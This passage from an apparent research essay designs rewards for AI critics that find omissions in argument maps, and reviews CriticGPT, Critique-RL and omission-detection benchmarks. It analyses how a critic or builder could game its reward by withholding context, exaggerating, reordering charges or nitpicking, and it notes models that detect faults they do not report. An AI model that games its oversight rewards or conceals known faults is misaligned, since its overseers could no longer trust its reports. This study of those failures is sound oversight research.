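*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes the same problem in a more general form. In its example, a buyer gives an event a 10% chance. One piece of information raises this to 40%, but further context lowers it to 20%. The paper measures the buyer's gain as the increase in the logarithm of the probability, so the first piece alone is worth log 4 and the two together are worth only log 2. A seller who knows both earns twice as much by withholding the context.

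A commenter on Hubinger's post made a related objection, that the adversary will look for the most persuasive arguments instead of the most relevant. Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, and hopes cross-examination will help.

Judges can't solve this by refusing to change their beliefs. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) points out that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. But a judge who therefore never changed their beliefs would also give no reward for the discovery of upkeep. It seems better for the judge to decide first whether a charge is true, and to measure belief only for charges judged true. This excludes false additions but still allows the bare figure of 240 million.

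Rewarding the critic by belief shift can also give it too little. For example, the map might omit a national grant towards the barrier as well as the upkeep, and support might stay at 70% after both are added. If the critic's reward is the difference between the judge's first and last beliefs, it gets nothing for finding two large omissions. The reader still needs to know about both, because the grant might fall through, or a reader might care whether local or national taxpayers bear the cost.

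Measuring belief after each charge would earn the critic 15 points for the fall and 15 for the recovery, so the critic would gain by ordering its charges to make the judge's belief swing back and forth. Hubinger worries about a similar problem, in which an adversary releases information in tiny pieces to earn more over time. The proposal therefore needs the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its reward for the current step. That would be hard to arrange for a critic that submits a whole list of charges at once.

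A simpler solution is to test each correction separately against the same draft. The charges about upkeep and the grant would then earn about 15 points each, whatever order the critic listed them in. Charges that describe the same omission in different words would have to share one reward.

Rewards for small shifts also need a rule. In another example from the discussion of Hubinger's post, a judge estimates the number of heads among many coins while seeing only one coin at a time. Each coin moves the estimate by half a head, so an adversary can keep gaining reward without bringing the judge close to the true total. A critic could similarly gain more reward from twenty charges worth one point each than from upkeep. Rewarding only shifts of at least 3 points would prevent this, but might ignore small omissions that add up.

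### Measuring belief after the builders reply

The builders can explain why the figure of 240 million is misleading, and they lose points if they leave it unanswered. If the judge states a new belief only after reading their reply, support should end up near 55%, and the critic gets about 15 points whether or not it mentioned discounting. The critic therefore no longer gains by hiding context that the builders can supply.

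This also gives the builders a bad incentive, since they gain by shrinking the shift in support. A confident but weak reply might bring support back up to 65%. Allowing the critic one brief reply would limit this.

The judge should also keep useful replies on the map. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice, who can learn that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy and that boiling removes the toxins. If they use the fact about boiling only to decide which other information to buy, and no longer have it when choosing the meal, they will eat rice instead of boiled legumes, the best option. In the flood example, the discount rate similarly matters to both the judge's ruling and the city's choice.

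A more ambitious method would add a second judge. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), from which the method borrows, proposes a way to pay forecasters for predictions that nobody will ever be able to check. Forecasters report probabilities one after another, and the market may close at random after any report. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the rest are paid according to how much they improved on the previous report, measured against the final report instead of the truth. The final report is a reasonable reference because the final forecaster has seen all the earlier ones.

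For a map, the second judge would read the whole exchange for a fixed fee. Let b₀ and b₁ be the first judge's belief before and after the charge, and let r be the second judge's belief. The critic would earn

r·log(b₁/b₀) + (1 − r)·log((1 − b₁)/(1 − b₀))

Suppose the second judge settles on 0.55. With natural logarithms, the honest upkeep charge, which moves the first judge from 0.70 to 0.55, earns 0.050, while an exaggerated charge that moves the first judge to 0.45 earns only 0.030. If the second judge instead considers upkeep irrelevant and stays at 0.70, the honest charge loses 0.047. The formula therefore rewards exaggeration less and penalizes charges that don't move the second judge.

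Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in their market, but they assume that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and that their private information is independent given the true answer. Two judges of a question about values may well start from different beliefs. If both are language models, they will probably also share some errors, which the second judge will then confirm.

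Builders may also concede when they are right. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenged language models' answers to scientific questions. In biology, Qwen3-max changed 6.98% of its right answers to wrong ones after the challenge, and its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. The researchers trained smaller models with a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for abandoning a right one, 0.6 for keeping a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. This training improved accuracy after criticism, but it needs questions with known answers.

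On a map, the price of conceding has to discourage needless surrender. Let the builders lose k when they concede, lose v when they contest a charge and fail, and gain c when they contest it and succeed. They should contest whenever

p < (k + c)/(v + c)

With v = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 0.5, they contest any charge that has less than a two in three chance of being upheld. If the penalty for conceding is only 0.1, the threshold drops to 40%, so they will concede some charges that the judge would probably have rejected.

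### Disputes about weight

A belief shift can show that a weight matters, but not which weight is correct. The judge could weigh the construction jobs without seeing the builders' figure, then weigh them again after reading the charge and the reply. The critic would earn a reward if the judge's weight moved towards the one it proposed. This gives the designer something to reward, but it measures one judge's priorities, and the critic may learn mainly to predict them. Grace's argument helps little here because another judge with the same evidence might still value the jobs differently.

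Alternatively, the map could give a range, such as a weight of "medium to high" for row 4, with a note that the higher weight suits a reader who cares most about local employment. The judge can then see whether the range matters. If support for the barrier is 56% at one end and 58% at the other, the dispute hardly affects the conclusion, but support that ranged from 45% to 58% would change which option the reader prefers. Builders could avoid every charge by giving all their rows the widest range, so wide ranges should reduce their reward.

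The map could also record both sides' reasons without any ruling. This is the most cautious choice on a question of value, but it gives the critic no reason to look for misweighted rows.

Disputes about facts should probably be handled separately from disputes about priorities. If the builders had assumed the jobs were permanent, the critic could charge them with misrepresentation and earn the full reward. If everyone agrees the jobs last three years and disagrees only about how much that matters, the map should give a range with both sets of reasons. The critic could still earn a small fixed reward when the range is wide enough to change the conclusion.

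### Dividing the loss among builders

Splitting every loss equally weakens each builder's reason to search. Suppose four builders will lose a total of 3 points over a missing consideration, and one of them could halve the chance of that loss with a search that takes effort worth 0.5 points. The search would save the group 1.5 points on average, but the searcher's share of that saving is only 0.375. This is less than the value of its effort, so it doesn't search.

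Making every builder lose the full 3 points would solve this, because the searcher would then save 1.5 points itself. The scoring would no longer be zero-sum, since the builders would lose 12 points between them while the critic gained 3, but the two sides' interests would still conflict. All four builders might also waste effort on the same search, and the heavier penalty would encourage them to pad the map with anything a critic might mention.

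Individual penalties avoid some of the duplication. Each builder could take responsibility for one area, such as costs or residents, and the builder in charge of costs would be penalised for omitting upkeep. Builders would then search their own areas more carefully, but they would have less reason to mention a gap in someone else's. Some omissions also wouldn't belong clearly to any one area. For example, it isn't obvious which builder should have noticed that the city could protect the centre and pay only the outskirts to move.

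Combining shared and individual penalties carelessly can make omissions more common. Suppose the author of a faulty row loses one point, while four builders split a one-point loss for a missing row. One builder has a relevant fact but isn't sure of it. If it adds the fact, it has a 30% chance of facing an upheld charge, so it expects to lose 0.3 points. If it leaves the fact out, the critic will successfully charge the omission 80% of the time, so its expected share of the loss is 0.2 points. Unless the coverage reward for the new row is more than 0.1 points, the builder does better to leave the fact out.

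To avoid this, the builder responsible for an omission should lose at least as much as it would for an honest mistake. For both faults, that builder could bear half the loss while the others split the rest. In this example, its expected loss would then be 0.4 if it left the fact out and 0.15 if it added it.

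## Training a model to criticise: from CriticGPT to finding omissions

Rewarding good charges only helps if some model can write them. OpenAI researchers have trained models to criticise summaries and, later, computer code. The work on summaries is less well known but closer to the hybrid, because most of the faults the model pointed out were omissions.

### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. One passage is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The question is about the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, and the critique is that the answer should mention the video game.

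People wrote thousands of critiques like this one, and Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate them. In the main experiment, paid labellers listed as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others could see up to eight critiques from the model and adopt any they agreed with. The summaries came from the model, people doing the task honestly, and people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than those working alone, and they found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54%.

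A longer list could just mean that labellers were accepting bad critiques. The misleading summaries provide a check, because their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Labellers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The writers also judged the labellers' critiques, and accepted 73% of those written alone and 71% of those written with help, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

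Saunders and colleagues also sorted the critiques by kind. A coverage critique is a claim that the summary leaves out relevant information, and an accuracy critique is a claim that it gets something wrong. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage. When labellers had help, coverage critiques increased the most, while accuracy critiques rose modestly. Most of the extra faults were minor, like the car park in the flood example, but labellers found more serious ones too.

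This is the most direct evidence that a trained model can help people find omissions, but the task was easier than checking a map. Everything a summary could wrongly omit was in the passage, so the model only had to compare two texts. A critic could find the renters' objections in the flood builders' survey file this way, but if no report in the file mentioned upkeep, the critic would have to think of it itself.

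Saunders and colleagues also doubt that critiques suit subjective tasks, where people's preferences differ and there may be no answer that everyone accepts. But they see one use for a critic there, since each person can rank the critiques they care about without having to find them all. Readers can do the same with a map that includes the critic's charges.

### Noticing a fault and explaining it

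A model may be able to tell that a summary is poor without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. To test discrimination, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To test critiquing, they had the model critique each answer and a person judge how severe the alleged faults were, then kept the answer with the less severe critique.

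On summaries, discrimination picked better answers than critiquing did, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The models apparently knew of faults that they didn't mention in their critiques, though some of the gap may instead come from models learning to recognise a careless labeller's writing style. On addition and reading comprehension, critiquing did better than discrimination.

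In the hybrid, a critic with this gap might detect that a map looks incomplete but have no specific omission to report. Because the critic gets no reward for a suspicion alone, it has an incentive to put its suspicions into words, but that incentive doesn't help if the model is unable to do so.

Saunders and colleagues also simulated a short debate, in which one answer faces one critique and a model judges whether the critique is helpful. They used it to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was misleading. This method did worse than asking the model whether each summary had a flaw, even when the critique was the best of many. One explanation they offer is that the judging model gave high scores to nitpicks. This gives some support for rewarding a charge based on how material it is, not only on whether it is valid.

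### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

A model that imitates people is unlikely to write a critique that no person would have written. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their model, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family and criticises code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
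2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three are by models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates whether each one catches the bug, misses other severe problems, or contains false or trivial complaints, and how good it is overall.
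4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The check in step 2 removes the easiest bugs. If the existing critic finds a bug with probability q on each run, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug the critic finds nine times in ten therefore passes 27% of the time, and one it finds half the time passes 88% of the time. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler.

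When the trained critic is in use, a search assembles its final critique. Each comment starts by quoting a passage of the code. The search makes the model begin with a quotation, samples four versions of the comment and keeps the two with the highest reward scores. It then extends each of those in four ways with another quotation and comment, keeps the best two again, and goes on for four rounds. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

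R + λ·h

where R is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose a critique with two passages has a score of 1.0, and one with four has a score of 0.7. The longer critique wins if λ is above 0.15. By changing λ, OpenAI can make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it, much as a designer of the hybrid can by changing the penalty for rejected charges.

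Inserting bugs is laborious, but it seems to have been essential. Contractors agreed much more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without inserted bugs did far worse on both inserted and natural errors, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the contractors' inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. People would probably agree even less about critiques of a map, so a known fault should be at least as useful there.

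### What CriticGPT could do

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on natural errors, using bugs that ChatGPT had made and an earlier reviewer had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. Because a reviewer had already caught every bug in this test, the result is weak evidence about errors that people miss. On the inserted bugs, which are harder to spot, contractors preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time.

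CriticGPT also led ordinary ChatGPT by 63% to 37% on natural errors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. A larger model would also have caught more bugs without special training, but McAleese and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs.

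In a further test that went beyond code, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". People then rechecked the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

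The two percentages are hard to compare, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. People who have just read a critique may also be more likely to lower an answer's rating. Still, most of these answers contained no code, so some of what the critic learned from bugs carried over to other subjects.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more false and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better trade-off than the model did alone at any length. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and had fewer invented problems. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so people seem to have been more useful for filtering complaints, which is also the judge's job in the hybrid, than for finding them.

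The critic did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs correctly solved a difficult competition problem. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they gave contractors only one critique of each program. They suspect the critic failed to help because more computation went into finding the pairs than into critiquing them. A hybrid in which several builders search at length and one critic reads the result quickly could have the same problem.

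The CriticGPT experiments also complicate the idea that a model notices more faults than it can explain. They included separate models trained to detect whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can evidently reveal faults that a yes-or-no check misses.

### Two mismatches with the hybrid

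CriticGPT was rewarded according to human ratings of its critiques. It had no opponent, because ChatGPT lost no reward when CriticGPT found a bug. Its success therefore shows that a model can learn to find faults, but it doesn't show that opposed rewards would make the model find more of them.

Nobody replied to CriticGPT's comments, and contractors gave each critique a single overall rating, so one good comment could make up for several poor ones. In one published example, CriticGPT finds a real security hole in a program that opens files, then complains that the program opens them only for reading, although that was all the user had asked for. In the hybrid, the builders could contest the complaint about reading, and the critic would lose points for it while keeping its reward for finding the security hole.

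The other mismatch is that CriticGPT has to quote text before it can comment, and an omission has no text to quote. This matters less in code, where a missing step usually has an obvious place. In another example, CriticGPT quotes the line that returns a decrypted message and points out that the program never converts the message back to ordinary text. On the flood map, a critic could quote row 3, about costs, and point out that it leaves out upkeep. But the option of protecting the centre and paying only residents of the outskirts to move doesn't belong to any one row. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its work, which covers errors that someone can point out in one place but not errors spread across an answer.

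Saunders and colleagues had already found a partial solution. When their labellers highlighted text to support a coverage critique, they had to mark the omitted passage in the source rather than a passage in the summary. A critic of maps could likewise begin a charge of omission by quoting a source. If no source mentions the consideration, it could begin with the row it proposes to add. The search would then count charges instead of quoted passages. Charges without a quotation need the closest checking, because the critic can make them up more easily.

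### Training by deletion

OpenAI's method of inserting bugs could be adapted to omissions by removing something from a good map. The training would run like this:

1. Several builders with ample time and sources write a fuller map than usual.
2. A program deletes one consideration, renumbers the rows and removes any reference to it.
3. An existing critic tries three times to find the gap. The designer keeps the example if it fails at least once.
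4. The critic in training reads the shortened map and files charges.
5. It earns a reward if one of its charges names the deleted consideration.

For example, if the fuller flood map had a row on upkeep, the program would delete that row, and the critic would have to point out that someone must pay to maintain the barrier after year 20.

Deleting a row is much easier than inventing a subtle bug, so a program could produce thousands of examples. Hiding the deletion is harder. If the program deletes row 2, on floods that exceed the barrier's design height, row 1 still contains the claim that the barrier's protection "holds up to the barrier's design height", which would reveal the gap. McAleese and colleagues worried about similar traces in code, and confirmed that small models had trouble telling altered programs from unaltered ones. The same test would work for maps. If a small model can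 easily tell which maps are missing a row, the critic may be learning to spot traces of the deletion instead of missing considerations.

Deletion also makes it easier to measure how material an omission is. The designer can show the judge the map with and without the deletion, and set the reward by how much the judge's belief differs between the two. Because the judge sees both versions before the critic writes anything, the critic can't raise the reward by exaggerating.

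A charge that doesn't match the deleted row is harder to score. It may be false, or it may identify a real omission that is also missing from the fuller map. Penalising all unmatched charges would teach the critic not to report omissions that nobody else has noticed, which are the most valuable ones. It would be better to send unmatched charges to the judge under the ordinary rules. OpenAI's rating form similarly let contractors rate a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own description of the bug, and they occasionally did.

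### What deletion cannot teach

The program can delete only considerations that some builder has already thought of. If no builder thinks of protecting the centre and moving the outskirts, that option never appears on the fuller map, so the program can't delete it. The critic therefore gets no practice at finding considerations that all the builders miss.

CriticGPT had a version of this problem. McAleese and colleagues report that, before they added the search, the model learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A critic trained by deletion could similarly learn what builders usually write. If nearly every fuller map has rows on cost and legal risk, asking about them will earn good rewards, and the critic may do little more than go through a checklist of common rows.

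However, CriticGPT was trained mainly on inserted Python bugs and still found problems in answers that were mostly not code. A critic might likewise learn a general habit of checking for what a map has left out. We can't tell from these results, because they don't separate faults a reviewer carelessly overlooked from faults no reviewer would have thought of.

The critic would be able to learn more if better-informed people wrote the fuller map. Saunders and colleagues suggest that where the truth is unknown, the judgments of more knowledgeable people could stand in for it. Flood engineers and residents of the district might write the map, while the critic in training worked only from the city's file. Designers could also use old decisions, pairing a plan written before a barrier went up with a record of what later went wrong. Those omissions would be ones the planners really made, but the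 critic might reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of inferring it from the plan.

Rewarding the critic according to a judge's rulings can also train it to find problems that people couldn't have labelled in advance. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security weakness that nobody has discovered. People can't label code as having the weakness, because they don't know it exists, but they might be able to confirm it once a critic points it out. It would be sensible to train the critic on deletions first, where there is a known answer to check against, and then reward it for criticisms that a judge upholds.

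### Why better revisions are a poor guide on their own

A designer could also reward the critic whenever its advice leads to a better map, without relying on known faults. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on mathematics problems. An actor model answers a problem, a critic model judges the answer and gives advice, and the actor answers again. Training updates only the critic.

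They tried three rewards that depend on the actor's revised answer. The first gives the critic 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts the original answer's score from that. The third gives 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, but only 0.2 if a right answer stays right. The critic became too cautious with the first two rewards and rarely got the actor to fix a mistake. With the third, it became too aggressive and led the actor to abandon correct answers.

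A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic assigns probability p to an answer being wrong. If it advises a change, the actor repairs a wrong answer 30% of the time and always makes a right one wrong. If it advises no change, the answer stays as it was. Under the first reward, the average reward is 0.3p for advising a change and 1 − p for leaving the answer alone, so the critic should advise a change only when p is above 77%. Subtracting the original score makes no difference, since the critic can't affect it. Under the third reward, the average for leaving the answer alone is only 0.2(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 40%. How often the critic advises a change therefore depends on how well the actor repairs answers and how the designer set the rewards.

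Xi and colleagues found that none of these rewards made the critic better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. It improved on one group and got worse on the other. They therefore trained it in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. In the second, it earned a reward for a correct revision as well, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned in the first stage. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 7-billion-parameter models as both actor and critic:

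| Critic | Actor's final accuracy | Critic's accuracy at judging the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Best earlier method rewarding only revisions | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Two-stage training | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Judgement improves much more than final accuracy. Recognising a mistake doesn't guarantee that the actor can fix it. The separate stages also matter less than they might appear to from the table. In tests with a smaller model, skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy only from 48.6% to 47.6%, probably because the second stage also rewards correct judgement.

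Xi and colleagues' results suggest that a critic learns poorly when its reward depends on someone else's repairs. For the hybrid, this is a second reason, besides the incentive to stay silent, not to give the critic a share of the reward for a better map. A critic that found the missing upkeep would get no reward if the builders then wrote a bad row about it. Rewarding the critic for each charge that the judge upholds avoids this problem.

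The two-stage method requires knowing whether the original answer was right, and nobody knows that about a map. Deleting a row from the map provides a substitute, because the designer knows which row is missing. Xi and colleagues also tried a task without a single right answer, summarising news articles, and used a reward model's scores in place of known answers. The average score was 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with the trained one. This is mildly encouraging for maps, but the same reward model provided both the training signal and the final score, so the critic may partly have learned what that model scores highly.

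### Weak critics of stronger models

If the critic uses a different model from the builders to avoid shared blind spots, it may also be less capable than they are. Xi and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter critic with an actor ten times its size, and the actor's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 79.1% to 80.3%. The critic still helped, but much less than it helped an actor of its own size.

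*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on some tasks. A strong model answered, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, even though the critic could solve only 40% of the 60 on its own.

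It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the critiques. The baseline was a strong model that answered once, and no experiment had it revise its answer without a critique. Jin and colleagues also gave the strong model critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On IFEval, accuracy was still 68.3% with these bad critiques, compared with 61.6% without any revision, so much of the gain on that test may have come from having a second try. On difficult science questions, bad critiques made the results worse. When the strong model had four attempts at each question, at least one was right 68.2% of the time with bad critiques and 74.8% of the time with no critiques.

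Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the strong model. They kept a critique only if it met a standard for relevance and usefulness and the revised answer was correct. The strong model learned to answer without a critique as it would have with one. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The critic did not learn from this process, so the method improves only builders.

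The same procedure could work on shortened maps. The designer would keep each critique that led the builders to restore the deleted row, then use those examples to train the builders to leave out less in their first draft. This training would change what is left for the critic to find, which matters when the builders and critic train together.

A weak critic may be more useful for giving advice than for filing charges. Jin and colleagues count a critique as helpful even if it gives only a general direction, such as that a condition is missing or that the model should check a boundary case. "The costs look incomplete" might prompt a strong builder to think of upkeep. But a judge couldn't uphold it as a charge, because it doesn't name the missing consideration, so the critic would be rewarded only if the critic itself thought of upkeep. Builders who expect to lose points for an omission would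 also have little reason to act on the hint before the judge rules.

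## Whether models can notice what is missing

A critic has to name an omission to be rewarded for it. Language models are much worse at finding what a text leaves out than at finding errors in what it contains, although some ways of setting up the task help a lot.

### Deleted lines

The easiest version of the task gives a model the complete text to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A short program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

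Each model received an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. Recall alone would have been a poor measure, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code, where no model did better than 40%.

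The models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tried all scored close to 99.5%. The same models had scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% when lines were deleted. Part of this difference is probably because lines from Harry Potter stand out in an old poem.

The researchers suspect the cause is how transformers, the usual design for language models, process text. A transformer works out which other words to draw on as it reads, and a deleted line leaves none. When the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. That fits the explanation, but the markers also show where to look and how many lines to find, which would help any reader. A critic can't mark the gaps in a map this way,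 because it would already have to know where they are.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If the same were true of maps, critics would struggle most with good maps, which omit little. But the pattern may not carry over, since Fu and colleagues think it arises because a long run of deleted lines is easier to recite.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score much higher on the same test. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can find what a map is missing, because omissions from maps are rarely deleted lines and the critic has no complete original to compare the map with.

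### Omissions in clinical notes

Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A second language model can then judge the draft by comparing it with the transcript. This is closer to criticising a map, because the judge has to work out which parts of the consultation belong in the notes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differ by a single error. In 298 pairs, one note lacks a fact that the transcript establishes, such as an allergy. In the other 202, one note contains something added or altered. They tested eight versions of an LLM judge and measured how often each scored the faulty note lower than the intact one, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and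 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no other version to compare it with. Telling it to look for omissions makes it flag more notes but doesn't much improve its ability to tell which ones have omissions. When Fox and colleagues changed a yes-or-no judge's instructions from checking accuracy to checking accuracy and completeness, it flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, up from 9.6%, but also 31.8% of the intact notes, up from 8.9%. Asking it eight times and combining the answers didn't solve the problem, and neither did an automated search for better instructions. Rewarding a critic for reporting omissions could have the same effect, which is another reason to penalize it for rejected charges.

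What did help was to replace the open question, whether anything is missing, with many closed ones. The researchers' pipeline works like this:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39.
2. Another call drops unsupported or repeated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the rest.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
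4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. The automated search had independently produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. That prompt did poorly until the judge had room to reason. It then caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions in a single call and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

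The single call catches more omissions and costs about a tenth as much, but it signals an omission only with a score below 10. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which a critic must do to file a charge, so its lower catch rate is more relevant to the hybrid. The pipeline did somewhat better on serious omissions, catching 39.7% of them.

Fox and colleagues run a judge of this kind commercially, so they have an interest in showing that automated checks can work. But their own product scored only 0.518 on omissions in the comparison.

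### Where the improvement came from

The pipeline gives the judge a list, makes it answer about each item separately, and uses more computation than a single question does. Fox and colleagues tried to separate these effects on 131 pairs with omissions:

| What the judge does | Reasoning first? | Score on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole note one score | No | 0.570 |
| Gives the whole note one score | Yes | 0.670 |
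| Gives one score, with a list of facts to look for | No | 0.634 |
| Gives one score, with a list of facts to look for | Yes | 0.699 |
| Answers separately about each fact | No | 0.786 |

Reasoning therefore closed about half the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline. It barely helped a judge whose instructions the researchers had carefully written by hand, raising its score from 0.635 to 0.649. Reasoning also made the judges better at noticing added and altered content, so the difference between the two kinds of error didn't shrink. The two scores with a list of facts each come from a single run, and the plain judge's score ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 across runs. The gap between 0.699 and 0.786 is therefore only suggestive, but the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline is much larger than that variation.

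How the answers are combined also matters. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a small difference because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Flagging every note whose share of listed facts fell below a threshold caught only 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A critic that gave a map an overall completeness score would similarly lose information that separate charges keep.

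The pipeline's weakness is that it checks only for missing content. It scored 0.661 at telling intact notes from those with added or altered content, worse than any of the eight simple judges, because an invented fact doesn't make a note less complete. A critic of maps would need to check separately for misrepresented rows by comparing each row with its source.

Both methods rarely or never noticed that a fact had been removed if the note repeated it elsewhere. When the researchers removed the main statement but left a restatement under another heading, the pipeline caught none of 57 cases and the single call caught 4. A doctor who checks the allergies section of such a note will not find the allergy, though one could argue that nothing is missing from the note as a whole. The same problem would arise on the flood map if the relations column of row 1 mentioned upkeep but no row gave its cost.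 The critic may well count upkeep as present, although a reader comparing costs in row 3 would overlook it.

Fox and colleagues then ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, of which 87 had an omission that a panel of models had verified. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87, and 34 of its flags on those notes appeared to name the same fact as the panel. It also flagged about 39 of the 174 notes in which the panel had found nothing wrong, so its precision was about 54%, or somewhat more if the panel overlooked some omissions. Real notes leave out many small things that the constructed ones contain, and real maps will also leave out many small things.

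### Recognising and listing

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models produce complete lists. In one task, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as that the word contains a double letter. It either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that satisfied the rule. The smallest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing.

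The models left items off the list even though they had been given every candidate, so a lack of ideas can't explain the failure. Confusion about the rule doesn't explain it either, because when Chen and colleagues asked for a short program that would apply the rule, the programs scored at least 0.98.

A further experiment is closer to a critic's job. Models reviewed answer keys, each of which was supposed to list the words that can express a given meaning. Some keys had two wrong words added, some had two right words removed, and some were left intact:

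| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Additions proposed per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest model seems to do better, but it restored more words partly by suggesting more. It proposed more than five additions to keys that needed none.

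The same thing happened with GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, on the lists of 15 words. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones. But it also proposed removing something from 64% of the intact keys and adding something to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves an advantage over indiscriminate editing of 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance. A critic like this would look capable if its designer counted only the omissions it found.

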